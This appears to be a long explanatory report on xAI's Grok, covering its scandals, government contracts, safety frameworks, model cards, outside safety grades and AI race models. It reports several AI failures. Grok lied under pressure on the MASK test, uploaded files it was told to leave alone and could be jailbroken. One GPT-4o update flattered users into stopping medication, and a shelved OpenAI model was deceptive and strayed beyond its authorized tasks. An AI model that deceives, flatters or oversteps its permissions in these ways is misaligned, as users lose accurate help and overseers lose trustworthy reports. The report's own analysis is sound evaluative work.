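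A Dutch court acted faster than the American courts, ordering xAI in March 2026 to stop producing nonconsensual nude images of people in the Netherlands or pay €100,000 for each day it failed to comply. Shortly before the hearing, the victims' organization that brought the case had shown that Grok could still make such images.

### Governments as customers

On July 14, 2025, six days after the antisemitic posts and while other officials were investigating Grok, the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI got contracts with the same ceiling. Officials had presumably chosen all four companies before the posts appeared, so the timing shows only that the posts didn't make the Pentagon wait, not that it approved of Grok's behavior.

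The posts briefly delayed another deal for xAI. WIRED reported that the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole federal government, dropped xAI from a planned agreement that summer, and that the White House later told the GSA to add Grok as soon as possible. In September 2025 the GSA agreed to offer Grok to federal agencies for 42 cents each over 18 months, which gave xAI a foothold in government but little revenue. In December, only weeks before the image scandal, El Salvador announced that it would bring Grok to more than a million public school students.

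The Pentagon's interest grew during the scandal. On January 12, 2026, the day Ofcom opened its case, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that Grok would join the military's networks, including classified ones. Axios reported in February that xAI had agreed to let the Pentagon use Grok in classified systems for any lawful purpose. Anthropic had refused that condition unless it excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon probably valued xAI's willingness to accept it more than a clean safety record. In August 2026 Grok became available on GenAI.mil, which gives the department's roughly three million staff access to commercial AI models.

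Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked Hegseth in September 2025 why the Pentagon had chosen a company whose chatbot had just praised Hitler. She wrote again in March 2026 about Grok's access to classified systems. Three other Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján, asked Apple and Google in January to remove X and Grok from their app stores, but both companies kept them. Inside the government, GSA staff found Grok too eager to agree with users and too easy to manipulate, the Wall Street Journal reported.

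Defenders of the purchases can fairly answer the image scandal by saying that the government version has different instructions and trained users, and that an analyst summarizing reports doesn't need a picture editor. That answer is less convincing for the other incidents. An unreviewed edit to Grok's instructions could distort an intelligence summary without anyone noticing, and a tool that uploads files it has been told to leave alone is a serious problem for anyone who handles secrets. The Pentagon can reduce both risks by running Grok on its own systems and controlling every update.

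### Is xAI's record unusual?

OpenAI has faced allegations of worse harm to individuals. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself in April 2025, sued the company that August. They say that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information about suicide methods. They also say that OpenAI cut short safety testing of the model, GPT-4o, to launch it before a Google product. OpenAI denies that it caused his death and says that ChatGPT urged him many times to seek help. Several more families sued that November. No similar group of lawsuits over deaths is known to involve Grok, but ChatGPT has far more users, and so more vulnerable ones, which could lead to more lawsuits even if the two were equally safe.

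OpenAI has also released an update too quickly. On April 25, 2025, it released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed bad ideas, such as stopping medication. Some expert testers had said beforehand that the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because ordinary users liked it in trials. It withdrew the update within four days and published a detailed account of its mistake. The failure resembled xAI's in July 2025, when that company also made its chatbot too compliant with users and tested the change badly.

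An equivalent to the image scandal is harder to find among xAI's rivals. WIRED had reported in December 2025 that people were also using ChatGPT and Gemini to turn photographs of clothed women into pictures of them in bikinis. But when Reuters gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama the same kind of requests, all three refused. Neither OpenAI nor Google had built its image tool into a social network where a stranger could post the result under the victim's photograph. Oh found that Grok's account was producing 84 times as many sexualized images an hour as the five leading deepfake websites.

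xAI also stands out for how often it has repeated the same mistakes. Twice in 2025 a change to Grok's instructions reached the public without adequate review, the second time after xAI had promised to prevent it. It announced a repair for the image problem that reporters defeated within days. Other labs have had serious failures and may have done more harm in total because of their size, but for a company with a small share of chatbot users, xAI has had an exceptional number of failures that simple tests before release would probably have caught.

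## How does xAI test its models for danger, compared with its rivals?

xAI tests its models on biology, hacking and honesty, and it has often published the results within a week of a release. It designed many of these tests itself, though, and it no longer publishes the scores that would make it hold a model back. In July 2026 outside reviewers gave it an F for its safety practices, well below Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

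### What frameworks and model cards are for

A safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it does when it finds them. Its main use is to settle hard decisions early, such as which test results would be unacceptable, because a lab with a finished model and a launch date has strong reasons to judge its results good enough. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies, including xAI, that have published a framework.

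A model card describes one model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Outsiders can use it to check whether the company followed its framework only if the framework sets limits and the card gives scores on the same tests. xAI's framework contained numerical limits for about ten months.

### How xAI's limits appeared and disappeared

In May 2024, at a government summit in Seoul, xAI and 15 other companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. xAI met the deadline with a draft, which it planned to finish within three months but took six to complete.

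| Version | Risks covered | Numerical limits |
|---|---|---|
| Draft, February 2025 | Malicious use, loss of control | None set; 15% on a virology test given as an example |
| August 2025 | Malicious use, loss of control | Answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions; lies less than half the time on the MASK test |
| December 2025 | Malicious use, loss of control | The same |
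| June 2026, now in force | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control; harmful manipulation | None published |

The virology test in xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025) covers practical laboratory problems, and expert virologists average 22.1% on it. xAI never adopted the 15% limit.

xAI (2025) published the finished Risk Management Framework on August 20. Its plan for biological and chemical weapons was the most developed part. With outside groups such as SecureBio and RAND, xAI had identified five steps at which an attacker is likely to need help, including getting restricted materials and carrying out certain experiments. Filters would watch conversations for these topics and decline to answer. xAI could exempt trusted users, such as safety auditors. For hacking it set no limit and relied on Grok's ordinary refusals, because outside tests had found Grok less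 capable than a human professional.

xAI (2025) updated the framework on December 30, partly to comply with a new California law. It kept both limits but wrote that the benefits of a release might outweigh a risk that a benchmark had identified. Its example was sensible: a model with strong hacking skills could do more good than harm if only trusted defenders had it. But xAI did not restrict the exception to cases like that, so it could in principle have released a model that missed a limit.

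The current version, by xAI (2026), covers more risks. It treats hacking as a core risk, with dedicated training, filters and monitoring. It also adds manipulation to the risks it covers, and it plans for attempts by both foreign governments and criminals to steal xAI's models. But it names no benchmarks and gives no numbers. xAI promises to release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, but it doesn't publish its standard for acceptable risk. It will do a full assessment at least once a year and "may" do smaller ones when it updates a model. At the pace of xAI's releases in the summer of 2026, a yearly assessment could miss several flagship models.

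The last two versions both assign "risk owners" to watch for problems and deal with them. If a running system makes a catastrophe more likely, xAI may shut it down temporarily. Neither version names the person or committee that decides whether to release a model. Musk controls the company, so he can presumably overrule anyone who objects.

### What the MASK limit measured

MASK tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. The model first answers a neutral question, to show what it takes to be true. It then answers again in a setting that encourages a lie, for example as publicist for a company with a scandal to hide. A mistaken answer doesn't count as a lie if the model gives the same answer in both settings.

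The limit xAI chose was very loose. By its own figures, Grok 4 passed despite lying in 43% of cases, and the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 passed despite lying in 49%. A developer can't rely on a model's account of its own behavior if the model lies almost half the time under pressure.

AI Lab Watch's September 2025 critique, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, went further and argued that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, in which a powerful model pursues goals its developers did not intend. A model could answer MASK's questions honestly and still sabotage its overseers when it had something to gain. xAI itself had acknowledged that a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. The company had not replied to the critique when AI Lab Watch republished it.

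The criticism is mostly right, though "almost nothing" is too strong. People who oversee a model depend partly on its answers, so a model that lies easily is harder to control. A bad MASK score is therefore a useful warning, even though a good one gives little reassurance. MASK is also public, so outsiders can run it. xAI could have kept the test, lowered the limit, and added tests of how a model behaves when nothing indicates that it is being monitored.

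The biology limit was closer to the danger it was meant to prevent, but it had a weakness too. Suppose a model answers 5% of restricted questions, and each new wording of a question has an independent 5% chance of getting through. After n attempts, the chance of at least one answer is

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

If safeguards fail 1 time in 20 and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success passes 50% at 14 attempts and reaches 90% at 45. Real attempts aren't independent, because a filter that recognizes a topic will usually catch rewordings too. But an average can also hide a single topic on which the filter always fails. The 1-in-20 limit didn't measure how well the safeguards hold up against someone who keeps trying, which matters most.

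### What xAI published with each model

xAI writes in xAI's *Trust & Safety* that it publishes a detailed card for each of its frontier models. The dates vary a good deal.

| Model | Release | Date of card |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | August 20, 2025 |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 19, 2025 | The same day |
| Grok 4.1 | November 17, 2025 | The same day |
| Grok 4.20 | February 2026 | April 7, 2026 |
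| Grok 4.5 | July 8, 2026 | July 14, 2026 |
| Grok 4.6 | August 12, 2026 | The same day; corrected August 17 |
| Grok 4.7 | September 21, 2026 | No card known |

xAI did launch Grok 4 without a model card, as reported. Eight days after the launch, Nolan (2025) wrote in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that xAI claimed to have tested the model but had published no results. Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic publicly criticized xAI. Their complaint was accurate, though both worked for competitors and other labs had also published cards late. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) appeared six weeks after the model became publicly available, too late to inform a decision about releasing it.

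A similar report about Grok 4.6 seems to have been wrong. Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026) said on August 13 that xAI had released the model without a model card. But the card is dated August 12, and Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Website* (2026), which tracks edits to the site, recorded a change to the list of model cards that day.

xAI's early model cards were short. The *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) concludes that the model presented a low risk overall. The *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes filters for biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material. xAI tested these filters by having Grok itself attack them. The *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) adds manipulation to the list of dangers. Grok 4.20 could also run as a team of agents, which might be able to do more than a single agent, but xAI did most of the tests on a single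 agent.

### Results for Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7

The model cards from summer 2026 are much longer, but they deal mostly with how useful the models are. These are the main safety results from SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026).

| Test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical virology questions answered correctly (safeguards off) | 65.5% | 67.4% |
| Score for exploiting real flaws in web applications (safeguards off) | 35.2% | 39.8% |
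| Risky hacking requests it carried out | 7.8% | 6.9% |
| Harmful requests it carried out under standard jailbreaks | 0.73% | 0.04% |
| Harmful requests it carried out in StrongREJECT, a public jailbreak test | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Dangerous biology requests it refused | 97.9% | 100% |
| Lies under pressure (revised MASK) | 0.67% | 1.90% |
| Self-harm conversations it handled badly | 0.50% | 0.84% |

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. Grok 4.6 resisted xAI's own set of jailbreaks better than Grok 4.5 did, but it did worse on the public set. xAI may have trained the model against attacks it already knew, in which case the public set is the better guide to how it handles new ones. All the failure rates are low, but a popular chatbot gets so many requests that even a 1% rate can mean a large number of failures.

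Grok's virology score is about three times the expert average that xAI gave in its draft framework. xAI nevertheless concluded that Grok 4.6 was below its framework's safety thresholds for dangerous knowledge and would give limited help to someone already trained. Outsiders can't check the claim about thresholds, because neither the December nor the June framework sets one for knowledge tests. The claim about trained users leaves out the people who would gain most, those with some scientific education but no laboratory experience. The model clearly contains the knowledge, so its safeguards matter more.

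xAI changed how it graded the test before the lying rate fell from 49% to under 2%, so the new scores can't be compared with the old ones or with the old limit. The revised test doesn't count an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role, which is a fair correction, since an actor reading lines isn't lying. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) also calls the result "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result", which means xAI had stopped treating its only limit for loss of control as a limit.

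The cards also contain little evidence about loss of control. xAI's June framework describes testing agents in simulated deployments, but the cards for Grok 4.5 and 4.6 report no results from such tests. Grok 4.5's card included a test of whether a coding agent claims to have done work it hasn't done, on which Grok scored 84%, better than its rivals. In another test, for political and other bias, 20.4% of its answers showed bias. xAI left both tests out of the next card.

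xAI treats one ability purely as an advantage that other labs also regard as a danger. An early version of Grok 4.6 spent five hours trying to make its own chat service faster. It tried 297 changes and proposed seven, and xAI put three of them into use, for speed gains of 1.5% and 3.1% in two stages of the work. The gains are small, but the frameworks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had in 2025 all listed AI research ability as a risk to watch, because a model that speeds up work on its successors leaves people less time to check them. It isn't one of the four risk areas in xAI's framework.

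xAI announced an entirely new set of safeguards with Grok 4.7. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) reports that the model let through 3.3% of risky requests on HackerBench, xAI's own hacking test. Grok 4.6 let through 6.9%, but the two figures can't be compared directly because xAI had changed the test. xAI also began giving selected security companies access to hacking abilities that it blocks for everyone else. The announcement has two paragraphs on safety and nothing on honesty or loss of control. This is a serious gap, since Grok 4.7 has a new and larger base model and the results for Grok 4.6 may not apply to it.

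### How outsiders rate xAI

The broadest comparison comes from the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 letter calling for a pause in advanced AI development. A panel of academics and governance experts grades each company on its public documents and its answers to a survey, which five of the eight companies completed in late 2025 (Fortune, 2025). The grades below come from the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which uses the American school scale, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F.

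| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) | F (0.65) |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |

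xAI had a D and 1.17 points in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), slightly ahead of Meta. Seven months later it had dropped from fourth place to seventh, while Meta had risen to fourth. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the institute's finding that the largest companies had weakened important commitments, so xAI was not alone in loosening its rules. Even Anthropic got only a D+ for its plans to control AI much more capable than people.

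These grades measure practices and paperwork rather than how dangerous each model is, and a company can raise its grade by publishing more. The summer index came out just before Grok 4.5, so it doesn't reflect the longer cards that followed. The institute is unlikely to be hostile to Musk, who signed its letter and gave it $10 million in 2015. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates only the frameworks, reached a similar ranking in July 2025, with 35% for Anthropic, 33% for OpenAI and 18% for xAI, which then had only a draft framework.

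Tests of the models themselves also went badly for xAI at first. Microsoft's *Grok 4*, a page in its cloud catalog of AI models, says that Grok 4 was less aligned than the other models Microsoft had evaluated, with a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on safety and jailbreak tests. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, but it also sells Grok, so it had little reason to put customers off without cause. In January 2026, during the image scandal, Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated the risk of Grok's app, website and X account "Unacceptable", partly because of poor age checks. The group reviews technology for families, so its rating mainly covers dangers to young users rather than weapons or loss of control. METR's estimate of how long a task Grok 4 could complete measured ability, not safety.

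xAI's best outside result came in August 2026. LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, gives models two kinds of task: dangerous requests disguised as ordinary research, which they should refuse, and routine research that merely resembles something dangerous, which they should complete. A model can't win by refusing everything. Grok 4.6 came first, and by xAI's account it was the only model to score above 50% on both kinds. xAI reports that Grok 4.7 later took first place with 62.4%.

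The LatchBio result is better evidence than xAI's own hacking test, where Grok 4.6 carried out 6.9% of risky requests and GPT-5.6 Sol carried out 35.7%. xAI decides which requests a model should refuse on that test, so a rival that deliberately allows more security research will look worse. But the LatchBio score was only somewhat above 50%, which still means many mistakes, and the version that ranked first was not the one xAI had launched. LatchBio had tested earlier versions of Grok 4.6, which did significantly worse. This suggests that xAI can improve its safeguards quickly, but also that the model people use may soon differ from the one described in its model card.

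### The people who do the testing

xAI's safety team, already tiny, lost senior people at the end of 2025. CNN reported in January 2026 that three of them had announced their departures: Vincent Stark, the head of product safety; Norman Mu, who led safety work on the later stages of training; and Alex Chen, who led work on Grok's personality and behavior. In February a former employee told The Verge that safety was "a dead org" at xAI. Musk answered that safety was everyone's job, and that he didn't want a powerless department whose purpose was to reassure outsiders.

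Musk is right that even a large safety team is of little use if managers ignore it, and engineers who build a feature should think about how people will abuse it. But testing takes time, and a team under pressure to launch will tend to put it off unless someone is responsible for it and has the authority to delay a release. xAI says it is hiring safety researchers but gives no numbers. Its longer model cards and better biology results suggest that it put more work into testing in 2026, at least into tests of what Grok refuses.

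### What the law requires

Safety disclosure used to be voluntary. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 100 trillion trillion operations. Epoch AI's speculative estimate is that Grok 4 took about five times that many. Companies covered by the law must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the day they release it, summarizing their assessment of catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

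xAI wrote in its December framework that it complied with the law, but its later conduct makes this doubtful. Grok 4.5's card is dated six days after Axios reported the launch, and Grok 4.7 has no known card. xAI may have published the required information in some other form. The framework is also a problem, because SB 53 requires a company to describe the thresholds it uses to recognize a catastrophic risk. It allows companies to withhold details that would endanger the public or reveal trade secrets, but they have to explain what kind of information they left out. xAI's June framework has no thresholds and no such explanation. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is about 18 minutes of revenue for SpaceX's AI business at its third-quarter rate.

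Another California law, AB 2013, requires AI companies to describe their training data. xAI complied by adding a page to the end of its December framework. It listed public internet data and data from suppliers, users and contractors, and put the total at trillions to tens of trillions of tokens, but named no datasets. That same week, xAI sued California to overturn the law, arguing that it would force companies to give away trade secrets.

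The EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce this a year later. Companies can show they comply by following a code of practice with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all three chapters, and Meta signed none. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and said other parts of the code would harm innovation. It therefore has to show in some other way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

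xAI's June framework follows the safety chapter closely and took effect a month before enforcement began. The code requires measurable levels of risk, and xAI mentions such levels without defining them. It may have given them to the Commission, because signatories must send regulators their full framework but can publish a summary. If so, xAI may be meeting its European duties while telling the public less than it did in 2025. Breaking the rules could cost up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or about $550 million on SpaceX's 2025 figures, which gives xAI a much stronger reason to comply than California's fines do.

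## Does another competitor make AI development less safe?

In the best-known theoretical model of an AI race, an extra competitor usually raises the risk of a disaster. News reports suggest that competition has shortened safety testing at OpenAI and loosened release rules at Google. But there is little evidence that xAI in particular made any rival less careful.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended.

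A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e is 1. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, so a large μ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se to it. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, or se/μ = 1/n. This gives

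s = μ / (en),

or complete safety if the result is above 1.

The paper has separate formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies all three formulas to a race with μ = 2, where skill can count for up to twice as much as dropping every precaution. It compares a three-team race with a four-team race because three labs led the field when xAI entered.

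| What each team knows | 3 teams, enmity 1 | 4 teams, enmity 1 | 3 teams, enmity 0.5 | 4 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 33% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 50% | 60% | 25% | 36% |
| Everyone's capability | 53% | 61% | 32% | 39% |

Where there is any risk, adding a fourth team raises it by 7 to 17 percentage points. Halving the enmity in a four-team race reduces the risk more than removing a team does. Knowledge increases the risk here because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close, has more reason to take chances.

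Adding teams can occasionally lower the risk. If skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals. With μ = 5 and enmity at 0.5, adding a fourth team lowers the risk from 1.6% to 1.25%.

When every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by enmity. If enmity is 0.5 and the lead is 0.4, the leader's safety level is 0.8. A newcomer that cuts the lead to 0.2 reduces that level to 0.4, but one that stays in third place doesn't affect it.

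The percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes one race with one winner, but AI labs have repeatedly overtaken each other, and those that fell behind have kept selling their products. It also assumes that all teams are equally hostile to each other, which doesn't fit Musk, who was suing OpenAI while renting chips to Anthropic. The rent gives SpaceX a reason to want Anthropic to do well.

### Why safer technology may not help

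Safety research can fail to reduce risk if it encourages people to use more dangerous technology. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, study two states that can deploy a risky technology before they have learned to control it. When neither is using the riskiest version, making that version safer may reduce the total risk less than expected, or even raise it.

Suppose a cautious version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster and a powerful version has a 30% chance. Both states think 30% is too high, so they use the cautious one. Researchers then reduce the powerful version's risk to 15%, and both states decide it is now worth using. The risk from each deployment has risen from 5% to 15%. If the researchers had reduced the powerful version's risk to 3%, everyone would have been safer.

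AI companies face a similar choice. Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, so better filters will lead directly to the release of stronger models. Releasing those models is fine if the filters work very well, but it could leave the public worse off if the filters are only somewhat better.

The same paper finds that a state slightly behind a bitter rival may gamble on unsafe technology, and that catching up then lowers the shared risk. This only partly fits xAI, which was often a capable follower with weak safety practices. Its chatbot posted antisemitic messages the day before xAI launched Grok 4, which took first place on the Artificial Analysis index, so being behind can't fully explain the company's carelessness.

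Later work has changed one of the 2013 conclusions. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. According to Emery-Xu's summary, making capabilities public is less risky than keeping them private, except in those very decisive races. A team that learns it is far behind may compete less, while one that learns it is close may drop its precautions. The 2024 journal version adds that overestimating a rival can lead a competitor to spend too much on capability and too little on safety. Musk's forecasts for Grok 5 could have that effect if other labs believed them, though his record gives them little reason to.

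### The case for more competitors

Rivals can keep one company from gaining too much power, which is why OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to DeepMind. xAI is an awkward example because it is a counterweight to OpenAI and Google, but Musk alone controls it and nobody can remove him.

Competitors also have the skill and the motive to find each other's faults. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude models often refused to answer factual questions when they were unsure. Public criticism from researchers at both companies may also have helped persuade xAI to publish its overdue model card for Grok 4.

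Labs can compete on safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this through hiring. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such conversations, other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. This is his own account and he gives no examples, but the mechanism is plausible because a few hundred researchers have a lot of bargaining power.

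But buyers' preferences can work against safety. After Anthropic refused terms for classified military work, xAI accepted them, which made it easier for the Pentagon to do without a company that set conditions.

### Should a careful developer join the race?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk have each justified entering the field by arguing that powerful AI is coming anyway, so careful people should be among those building it.

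A simple calculation shows what the argument depends on. Let R be the risk of disaster if the careful lab stays out, r the risk if it joins and wins, and w its chance of winning. Let d be the extra risk it creates by making the other labs hurry. Joining lowers the total risk if

w(R − r) > (1 − w)d.

Suppose the lab has a 25% chance of winning and would cut the risk from 20% to 10% if it wins. Joining then helps as long as it adds less than 3.3 percentage points to the risk from the others. If the lab is less careful than it thinks and would only cut the risk to 18%, the limit falls to 0.7 points. If its example makes the others safer, joining helps even if the lab is no more careful than they are.

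The main objection to this argument is that every new lab can make it. Founders don't expect their own lab to be the careless one, but at most one lab can be the most careful. Each new lab also gives worried researchers another rival and another reason to start their own lab. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines.

The argument could still be true, but a founder's sincerity is poor evidence for it, so outsiders should look at what the lab does. By that standard, Anthropic has the strongest case of the three because the Future of Life Institute gave it the highest grade, though only a C+. Musk's case is the weakest because xAI got an F.

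Amodei admits a "real tension" in that a leading lab has more influence over others, but its lead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic leads others both to race faster and to copy safety standards he considers badly inadequate. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a lab can set an example from second place. This objection applies more strongly to Anthropic's pursuit of the lead than to its existence.

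### Has competition weakened safety work?

The most direct evidence is a Financial Times report from April 2025 that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside testers only days to examine new models. They had six months to test GPT-4, and one tester said that some dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. The newspaper's sources blamed the shorter testing on pressure to keep up with rivals. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster and that it had struck a good balance between speed and care.

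GPT-4o is the clearest case. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI's safety team had about a week to test the model, and that the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted the launch was stressful for its staff. It released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference.

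Launches often fall close together. OpenAI released GPT-4 on the same day as Anthropic's first Claude, and Google released Gemini 3 Pro the day after Grok 4.1. But when labs release this often, coincidences are common. Suppose five labs each launch a model every 60 days on random dates. The chance that at least one of the other four launches within a day of any given release is

1 − (1 − 3/60)⁴ ≈ 19%.

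With about 30 launches a year, chance alone would produce five or six such coincidences. Companies can also hold a finished model until a rival's announcement, which harms nobody. Close launch dates are therefore weak evidence that competition makes development less safe, unless there are also reports of rushed testing, as there were with GPT-4o.

New competitors have changed how fast established labs release models and how much risk they accept. In January 2023, The New York Times reported that Google, alarmed by ChatGPT, planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI. Two years later, after DeepSeek's R1 drew worldwide attention, Altman wrote that OpenAI would bring forward some releases.

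### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Several labs have written their competitors into their safety frameworks.

| Company | Version | What it says about other developers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | It may adjust its requirements if another lab releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic | October 2024 | It might lower its safeguards if another lab passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
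| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | Its adoption of the framework may depend on whether other labs adopt similar rules |
| Meta | February 2025 | Its main limits apply to models that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a rival's equally capable model weakens them |

OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to stop training if it could not make a model safe enough in advance. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

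There is a reasonable argument for such clauses, since holding back a dangerous model prevents little harm if an equivalent one is already on sale. But they also let the least careful lab lower the standard for everyone. Suppose three rivals each have an independent 10% chance of releasing an unprotected high-risk model in a given year, so the chance that at least one does is 27%. Adding a fourth rival that is just as careful raises it to 34%, but adding one with a 50% chance raises it to 64%. How careful a new lab is can therefore matter more than the number of labs.

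No lab has publicly said that it lowered its safeguards because of xAI. Kaplan's explanation shows that competition affected Anthropic's policy, but he was talking about the field as a whole.

### Two delays in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have also held back when doing so put them at a disadvantage. On September 28, 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorized to do.

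This is good evidence against the simplest version of the race model, in which two evenly matched leaders drop nearly all precautions. OpenAI and Anthropic had tied for first on the Artificial Analysis index less than three weeks earlier. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait, since few businesses want an agent that deceives them or goes beyond its instructions. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so the delay lasted no more than about six weeks.

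On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company mainly wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial in a race where the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

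Anthropic's six-week delay applied only to pretraining, and its other research continued. If it had stopped all progress for six weeks, its rivals would have gained about 30% in task length, at METR's doubling time of 3.6 months. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. At the same doubling time, two to three days is worth about 2% in task length. The delay was a commercial risk for Anthropic, but it slowed AI development very little.

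Anthropic also had the top-ranked model at the time, and caution is easier for a company in the lead. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) cites Axios's reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their strongest internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones.

### Did xAI change its rivals' behavior?

There is little evidence that xAI made AI development less safe. No rival is known to have reacted to Grok as Google did to ChatGPT or Altman did to DeepSeek. xAI held first place only briefly, and in the race model, a competitor in third or fourth place has no effect on a leader that knows how far behind that competitor is.

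The case that most suggests an effect from competition involves sexual content. xAI introduced flirtatious animated companions in July 2025. The next month Altman said he was proud that OpenAI had not put a "sexbot avatar" in ChatGPT, but in October he announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. He said the aim was to treat adults like adults and did not mention xAI. OpenAI later postponed the feature. Competition with xAI may have influenced the decision to allow erotica, but other chatbot companies were also making money from romantic and sexual conversation.

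xAI's clearest effect on a rival came through the Memphis chips it leased to Anthropic. If xAI had not existed, someone else might have bought those chips, but probably would not have had them running as soon. xAI may therefore have sped up the race more as a landlord than as a competitor. Faster progress leaves everyone less time for safety research, though in this case the extra computing power went to a lab with a better safety record than xAI's.

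### Proposals to slow the race

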